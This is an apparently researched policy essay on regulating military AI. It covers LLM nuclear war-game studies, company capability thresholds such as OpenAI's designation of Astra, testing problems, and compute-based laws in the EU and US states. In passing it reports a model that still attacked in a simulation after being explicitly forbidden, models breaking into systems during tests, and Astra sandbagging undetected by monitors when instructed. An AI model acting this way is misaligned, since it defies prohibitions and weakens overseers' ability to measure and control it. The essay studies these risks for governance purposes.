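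At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne attributes one of the three all-out nuclear wars to a deliberate choice by Gemini and the other two to the accident rule, although some of the paper's footnotes describe those two as choices as well.

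The setting was artificial, with fictional states, games that had winners, and some scenarios in which a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. No humans played for comparison, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries and a much larger sample. It varied the country and wording in 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on eight American and Chinese models. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

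The answers also varied between runs. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. The multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be.

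Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games and the benchmark's 2 per cent is a share of single answers, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the competitive setting, in which each side was responding to an opponent that kept escalating.

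Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is premature. They re-ran a version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider de-escalation. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per country per game to zero. Making the model's answers less random also reduced escalation. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because they tested one small model in ten runs per setting and some escalation remained. If these measures work on stronger models, an army could make them compulsory for crisis planning.

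All these experiments used general-purpose models, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also expects military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI. A model's tendency to escalate may therefore come from the developer's training. Because only a government can turn a model's recommendation into a war, armed forces have good reason to run their own crisis tests, but general testing of the model would still protect them. A crisis could also start on the civilian side, for example if a criminal's AI agent attacked a power grid and the victim blamed a rival state.

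### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command is the clearest case for a rule that applies only to armed forces and their political leaders, because no company has comparable power. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did so jointly with the United States in November 2024. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls that a valuable first step. It also reports that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues on, for example, the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

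A promise that covers only the launch decision still allows AI in the steps before it. Early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could improve how such information is processed, checked and presented. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore argues that states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

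In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces made plans to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026).

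Human control failed at first, since people wrote the report and planned the operation, but it worked when people called the operation off. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) treats the incident as a textbook case of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. That may be right, but the account comes from four anonymous sources, and it is unclear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed before AI, but AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing where the data came from.

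Governments may also be tempted to weaken human control on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne summarises their earlier experiments, which suggest that a threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because humans have less control over it.

Conventional forces could develop a similar concentration of power. Officers and soldiers can refuse a plainly illegal order, which makes it hard for one person to misuse a whole army. Torges (2026) warns in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that if AI replaced enough of these officers and soldiers, a single hack, coup plot or misaligned system could subvert a decisive share of the force. Torges proposes borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command: proof that orders are genuine, limits on how much of the force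 one compromised part can affect, and checks on the person giving the orders. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two because they protect their control. They often resist checks on themselves, so those checks probably need outside rules.

These are strong arguments for special military rules, most of which would make little sense for a hospital. But rules on launches and command wouldn't make a chatbot better at identifying cargo. An analyst at a shipping insurer could get the same wrong answer from the same product, with much less at stake.

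### Weak correction from outside

Courts, customers and journalists correct many mistakes in civilian AI. Sullivan argues that armed forces largely escape this pressure, which makes military AI an "abnormal" technology. Doctors, for example, can be held liable for harm from an unfamiliar tool, so they adopt AI slowly. By contrast, armed forces gain from even small advantages over an enemy, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy subjects exercises to a funding review if they don't make meaningful use of AI.

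When military AI fails, more of the harm also falls on people other than its developers. Sullivan's example is "Test in Ukraine", a programme that lets foreign companies try products on the battlefield. The companies get performance data in real time, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk.

Mistakes by military AI are also harder to find. If a chatbot invents a legal citation, the judge is likely to notice, and if hiring software discriminates, the applicants can sue. After an air strike, it may be impossible to establish who was in the building. The evidence is often classified, and American law lets the government withhold state secrets in court.

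Outside correction exists but is weak. Keating reports that a strike hit a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, probably because of outdated data in Maven, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Palantir then upgraded the software so that it re-checks the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. Journalists also exposed the ship incident, but only months later and with the help of anonymous officials. In both cases the correction came after the dangerous decision.

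The contrast with civilian life is weaker for frontier AI companies than for hospitals. The companies also compete hard and keep secrets, and most of the harm from a pandemic or a major cyberattack would fall on other people. Victims may not notice a failure either, as the break-ins by Claude models showed. Courts and customers are good at correcting common, visible errors but much less useful against a rare catastrophe, whoever causes it.

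Sullivan doubts that civilian frameworks would be enough for armed forces. Sullivan wants legal requirements that apply earlier, during design, stronger review before deployment, and oversight bodies that can handle secret material. These changes would add to the duties on military AI, whereas an exemption would remove one of the few remaining sources of outside pressure.

### Whether commercial models are fit for military use

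Another argument for separation concerns the products themselves. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial foundation models. They focus on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, which they think have been neglected in a debate about narrower and more hypothetical dangers.

One of Khlaaf and West's reasons is that commercial models may contain personal data, and no reliable method prevents that data from contributing to surveillance or targeting. An adversary could therefore use a widely available model against the people whose data it contains. Khlaaf and West would also keep personal data out of commercial models, which would protect civilians even if no army bought one.

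Supporters of separate rules also worry about the supply chain. A commercial model depends on data, software and suppliers that the military doesn't control, so an enemy has more places to interfere. It might, for example, plant misleading text on websites that a company later uses for training. If the commercial and military versions are not properly separated, tampering with one could affect the other.

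The third reason is weak assurance, meaning a lack of good evidence that a system is safe enough for its job. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI testing with older safety engineering. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on general puzzles is little evidence of whether it can identify targets safely.

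Engineers traditionally begin with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets the threshold in a defined setting. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power. Starr thought technologists should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

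Engineers also rate the reliability of safety functions on four levels. At the lowest level, a function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01 per cent. In the simulation by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 still attacked in 12 per cent of samples after an explicit prohibition, a failure rate that would be too high for even the lowest level. The comparison is rough because the researchers restarted the model just before an attack it had already prepared, but it gives some idea of how far current models fall short of traditional standards.

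Khlaaf and West also accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have replaced established methods with vague tests of "capabilities" and "alignment", and have used a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify rapid military adoption. In their view, this lets technologists decide how much risk of death is acceptable.

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, which put speed ahead of both alignment and testing, supports the part of Khlaaf and West's charge about an arms race. The part about speculative catastrophe is less convincing. The memorandum cited competition as its justification, and someone who fears losing control of AI could just as easily conclude that armed forces should adopt it more slowly. Since they wrote, commercial models have also broken into real computer systems during tests, so at least some misalignment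 is no longer hypothetical.

The two kinds of testing also assess different things. A safety case for a targeting system covers whether it works acceptably in that role, but it wouldn't show whether a criminal could use the same model to attack a hospital. A capability test might show that, but not whether the model can tell a tank from a bus.

Separation would have its own drawbacks, because armed forces would have to build or commission their own models, which could also be misaligned. The Pentagon is instead speeding up its adoption of commercial models. The case for stricter assurance is still strong, but it isn't specific to the military. Khlaaf and West take their standards from nuclear power and aviation as well as defence, so their reasoning would also rule out using a poorly tested model in a civilian reactor's control room.

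### The laws of war and their subject

The laws of war already govern how armed forces conduct attacks. They permit some deliberate killing, which most civilian safety law exists to prevent, and they require judgments about civilian harm that banks and hospitals do not have to make. Lawyers therefore need to know which systems and decisions these rules cover. Sullivan argues that, at least in high-stakes operations, the rules should also shape design, so that AI systems are "lawful by default". Researchers have begun to test models for legal risk and harm to civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, adapts the escalation war games to measure both.

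This justifies a category for military decisions about force, but "military AI" is too broad. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes a narrower test with two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as failure in unfamiliar conditions. Machine learning must also contribute with some autonomy to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it.

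The test would cover targeting software but not office tools, and it would avoid arguments over whether a weapon is "fully autonomous". Some cases would still be unclear. The chatbot that assessed the Chinese ship's cargo contributed to boarding plans, which may or may not count as advice about lethal force. A rule limited to targeting software could miss intelligence errors of this kind.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that fear of extreme harm helped produce nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention, and could help produce dedicated rules for military AI. But the convention bans biological weapons no matter who holds them, and the paper's own examples include criminals attacking hospitals and power grids. This argument supports rules against catastrophic harm in general better than it supports rules that apply only to armed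 forces.

### Additional rules or an exemption

Military use can add dangers such as escalation, deception by an enemy and unlawful attacks. The model's existing dangers remain, so the developer's general duties should still apply. A defence ministry should also test the model in simulated crises that include false information an enemy might supply, and give it no launch authority. Critics of the boundary between civilian and military AI can accept these extra duties.

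Justifying an exemption requires a different argument, that a general duty would be harmful or impossible to apply in military use. This is sometimes true. A weapon can't meet a civilian requirement never to injure anyone, and a public report on a targeting system could help the enemy avoid it. But the remedy can be limited to the duty that causes the problem. For example, security-cleared reviewers could examine a secret report instead of a public one. States' unwillingness to accept foreign inspectors may be a practical reason to leave armed forces out of a treaty, but it doesn't make their systems safer.

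Sullivan judges that even modest international efforts to constrain military AI by law appear "dead on arrival", and sees little appetite for such limits in domestic law. If governments exempt military systems from general rules now and promise special ones later, those systems could be subject to neither for years.

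## How models are designated by dangerous capability

A rule can also depend on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. A company or regulator sets a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply, and then tests models against it. Designation is the formal decision that a particular model falls under the rule.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. It also describes these policies as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

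### From a route to catastrophe to a designation

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, its highest level, for cyberattack capability.

Designating a model by dangerous capability starts with a threat model, which describes a route to catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path from the model to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also have been impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must either take effect at once or be impossible to remedy.

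For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions. The attacker could be a well-funded organisation or a small group, civilian or military.

Few people can find a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, called a zero-day, and turn it into a working attack on a well-protected system, so OpenAI's threshold describes that skill. A model with suitable tools reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The lower threshold, High, includes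 automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

The developer then needs tests that approximate the threshold. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Sixteen markers track its progress on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants, which earns full marks. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and its final score is the average over all 41. A model can score high without reaching the threshold, because these flaws are already known and the test doesn't include the whole browser.

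Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, the source code of its targets and up to 64 AI helpers, but did not suggest where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of a browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

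OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews such results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability. It tightened its controls before making a final finding, which it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

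The decision involved judgment as well as measurement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts described complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Irregular, the outside testing company, found that Astra could exploit zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A stricter reader of the threshold might have rated Astra only High. OpenAI took the more cautious view, even though this delayed its product.

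The last step is to add safeguards. OpenAI wanted to protect against malicious users and against the model acting without permission. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automated monitors that can block answers, and put tighter limits on accounts it considered risky. Inside the company, it encrypted the model's files and began monitoring the reasoning and actions of every Astra system that used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

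OpenAI was least prepared for this last step. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules, continued some smaller-scale training, and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI knew when to act because it had set a threshold in advance, but it had to work out much of its response in a few weeks.

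### The companies' thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) use the same basic method with different thresholds. Some of the Google entries below come from *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: a novice could make a known weapon. Critical: an expert could make a dangerous new one, or the model could make one without human help | People with basic technical training could make a known weapon; a well-funded team could make a new one without a world-leading specialist | People with low to medium resources could pose a material risk of an attack, including a nuclear or radiological one |
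| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | None in its table of thresholds | A critical level for help with attacks |
| Automated AI research | High: equal to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Critical levels for speeding up or automating AI development |
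| Misalignment | Related abilities under study, with no High or Critical level | A widely trusted AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | An early-warning level for stealth and awareness of its own situation |
| Manipulation of people | None | None in its table of thresholds | A critical level for large-scale harm |

Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is surprising because the company restricts access to Mythos 5 due to the model's cyber skills. Evidently, a company can limit access to a model because of a danger its main safety policy doesn't list.

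Several thresholds specify the user's skill and resources, but not whether the user is a civilian or a soldier. The same advice could be decisive for a novice and useless to an expert, so the developer must decide whose abilities it is worried about before it can judge whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic comes closest to naming the military. It lists weapons development among the fields where automated research could threaten international security, although for now it tests only for automated AI research. It also expects that its misalignment threshold may one day apply to AI used in government.

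In March 2025, Anthropic added a policy threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 policy has no separate threshold for state programmes, although its threshold for new weapons could cover some of them.

The companies' policies differ on internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical. For models rated High for cyberattacks, it requires protection against misalignment when its staff use them on a large scale. Google DeepMind requires its measures against misuse only for external releases, but its measures on AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research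 than the models it has already analysed. All three policies govern only how a company handles its own models, so they wouldn't bind a defence ministry that trained one itself.

Anthropic made the biggest change of 2026. It had committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but since February it has separated the measures it plans to take alone from more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the change means a model can cross a threshold without committing Anthropic to every measure it considers necessary at that level.

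In April, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The GovAI reviewer welcomed the earlier warning these thresholds give, but found that the framework doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI kept its 2025 thresholds and published a second document in May to show how it meets its legal duties.

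OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company meets the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI. It covers the code's four systemic risks, and its top level for cyberattacks uses nearly the same words as the Critical threshold. But its definition of systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is far below the level of harm in the 2025 framework. It also adds levels for loss of control, most of them still exploratory. For manipulation, OpenAI prefers to rely mainly on monitoring models after release.

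Under these rules, OpenAI must not release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The EU and California impose the duties, but OpenAI wrote the levels it uses to decide whether it has met them. The document covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. A company can also fall under the EU's rules before anyone has found a dangerous ability, because the EU uses the amount of computing used in training as a first filter.

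### Problems with the evidence

Tests can understate what a model can do when it refuses to answer questions. Astra scored 63 per cent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI takes as the expert standard, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. Developers can correct for refusals this way or by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses.

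Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to deal with. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. That doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests assuming a cautious upper limit when a model may be sandbagging, but a developer with no reason to suspect sandbagging won't know to do that. The best available answer is to designate a model when the developer can't rule out the dangerous capability, as OpenAI did in August, and accept that some designations will turn out unnecessary.

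A high score also doesn't show how much harm a model could cause, as the trial with 153 beginners suggested. Astra scored about 56 per cent on virology troubleshooting questions, compared with 31 per cent for an expert at roughly the 80th percentile. Yet OpenAI treats it as High in biology only as a precaution and acknowledges that new laboratory trials could change its assessment.

Tests for the Critical biological level are even less direct. In one test, models predict how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses would let a virus enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set a provisional pass mark after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that choosing a mark is difficult. Developers can combine such tests with laboratory trials and expert review, but cyber tests are still more direct because a model can attack a real browser in a laboratory.

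Tests also become less useful once models reach the maximum score. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger successor. Material in Astra's training data may also have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data.

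OpenAI responded with a new test of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two zero-days during the test. New tests can restore useful evidence, but developers have to keep making them, and the scores are hard to compare with those of older models. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It promised a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for a definitive result.

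A correct test result can also go out of date, since a model may gain abilities from better tools or further training. Google DeepMind checks new versions for significant changes after further training. It also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that a model is less likely to reach a critical level between full assessments. OpenAI may reassess a model before letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. These methods work while the developer controls the model. If a defence ministry fine-tunes a copy on a classified network, the developer may never see the new version, so the ministry would need its own duty to test it.

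Finally, developers mostly assess their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior safety official make the final decision on risk assessments, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when an assessment's argument depends heavily on the risks competitors already pose. The GovAI reviewer found that Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

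Competition can also weaken the safeguards around a model whose dangerous abilities haven't changed. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere.

Companies reply that they use outside experts. Irregular and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra. Anthropic requires an external review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report omits important information, but Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to let the US government test models and their safeguards before release.

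OpenAI's willingness to delay Astra is good evidence that self-assessment isn't always self-serving. But self-assessment is still a weak basis for public rules, because OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the threshold and decided the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. An outside regulator could do this while using much of the companies' technical work.

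### The model and the product

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why a regulator has to decide exactly what it is designating. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cyber work. The US government briefly placed both under export controls in June 2026.

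Astra also has abilities that its safeguards keep most users from reaching. With its ordinary safeguards, it completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate an attack. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders, it completed 92 per cent.

A dangerous ability is best attributed to the model, and the ease of using it to the product. Someone who stole the weights could try to remove the safeguards, so protection against theft has to match what the model can do without them. A customer who uses the model through a company's website gets only the product, so limits on customers can depend on how well the product's safeguards work. Google DeepMind assesses a model's risk first without safeguards and then with them.

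If a regulator counted safeguards when deciding which models to designate, a rule might cover Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though a thief who took the weights of either would get the same model. Fable 5's status would also depend on whether anyone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic proposes to judge such a bypass by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible for deciding how urgently to repair a product, but the duty to protect the weights shouldn't change whenever someone finds or fixes a bypass.

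When the rules treat the product separately, the user's identity matters again. OpenAI counts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, reasoning that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. A developer might reasonably believe that about a military team that defends hospital networks or a civilian security company with a good record. It would be much harder to believe about a criminal group or a military unit that intends to attack another country's power grid.

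The unit's attack might be lawful in some circumstances, and the companies' thresholds don't determine whether a developer should help with it. Governments may not want developers to make that decision, and the Pentagon has asked for models free from company policies that limit lawful military use. A capability threshold therefore moves the argument over military users to decisions about access, after the developer has tested the model and protected its weights.

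### Four cases

The capability line can be tested on four cases, which differ in who made the model and what it can do.

| Case | Does a capability threshold cover it? |
|---|---|
| A. A bank uses a company's frontier model | Yes, if the model has a listed dangerous ability |
| B. A defence ministry uses the same model | Yes, on the same terms |
| C. An army builds a small model that only recognises military targets | No, under the current thresholds |
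| D. A government secretly trains its own frontier model | Only if the rule binds the government and someone with access can test the model |

The model has the same designation whether the bank or the ministry uses it, and the developer doesn't need to know who its customers are before the model is designated. If the ministry gets a version without cyber safeguards, or trains the model further, its version needs further checks that the bank's doesn't.

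The small targeting model isn't designated because it can't design a pathogen, break into a bank or automate AI research. It could still kill many people if it mistook buses for military vehicles. Gupta and Reddie want to cover such systems by testing models of any size for abilities relevant to weapons. The tests would be updated regularly and include an opponent trying to defeat the system. That could work for a model whose only use is finding warships. But the army already knows its system is a weapon, so rules on weapons and targeting would suit it better than a threshold for frontier models.

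The secret government model may be the most dangerous of the four, and no company policy applies to it. A national law could require testing by officials with security clearance who don't report to the people building the model. Some tests would need such officials anyway. OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because it can't fully study their development outside a classified setting. A foreign government would have no access to the model.

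## Drawing the line by computing power and developer size

Testers can judge a model's abilities only after a developer has built it and given them access. The amount of computation used in training is easier to determine, so the EU and three American states use it to decide which models to regulate. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Their rules apply to models whose training exceeds a set total, called a compute threshold.

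### Why computation became a measure of danger

Officials use computing power to draw the line mainly because of scaling laws. Researchers at Baidu and then OpenAI found that models improve fairly predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computation. Gupta and Reddie describe how these results turned a compute budget into shorthand for how advanced a model is. Reports of abilities that appeared only in large models then gave officials a reason to worry about particular thresholds.

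The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it infeasible to list every ability that a general-purpose model must have. They use computation instead because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in one number, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines describe it as an imperfect proxy for ability.

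Developers have to plan their computation in advance, so a rule based on it can apply before there is a finished model to test. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. California's law covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough computation to cross that law's threshold.

A training-compute threshold is useful for military AI mainly because a regulator can apply it without settling what the model is for. Training takes the same number of operations whether a bank or a defence ministry will use the model.

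### A worked example

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

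Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois use, so the model would have to meet the EU's strictest duties for models but none of the three states' duties.

The formula matches one of the EU's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidelines put its training computation at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers can also estimate computation from hardware use. In another example, a model with only 1 billion parameters took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model used nearly nine times as much computation, so a rule that counted only parameters would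 have ranked the two in the opposite order.

The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. The three states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the 400-billion-parameter model would cross their threshold if its developer used another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for those stages, nearly twice as much as the main run used.

### The rules in the EU and three American states

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
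|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect against theft | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments | As California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
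| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies have until August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market in August 2025 comply.

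The state laws share much of their wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, then signed changes in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law. Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

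All three states define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These criteria don't depend on whether the victim or the attacker is military.

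A developer that passes the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or risk assessments. In California and New York, the main fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law but wouldn't face those fines.

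The EU threshold is more flexible because it creates only a presumption. A company can argue that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10²⁵. The state laws have no such procedures. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. From January 2027, a state department will instead recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

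### Whether these laws reach military models

The three states regulate any "person" who trains a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to cover individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words in its Senate version. So an army laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not count as a developer in New York, and probably not in Illinois. California's law doesn't define "person", but American states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations.

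The laws would cover a company that trained a model for the Pentagon. They treat a model as deployed once its developer makes it available to a third party for use, which would normally include a military customer. The company would then have to publish a report on the model, though it could remove details to protect national security.

Two clauses limit what that report would achieve. All three states exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so the company wouldn't have to assess the danger of lawful military operations. It would still have to consider whether the model might escape control or help a criminal. California's law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a Pentagon contract that forbade publication could remove the duty to publish. New York's law has no such clause,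 although federal law could still override it.

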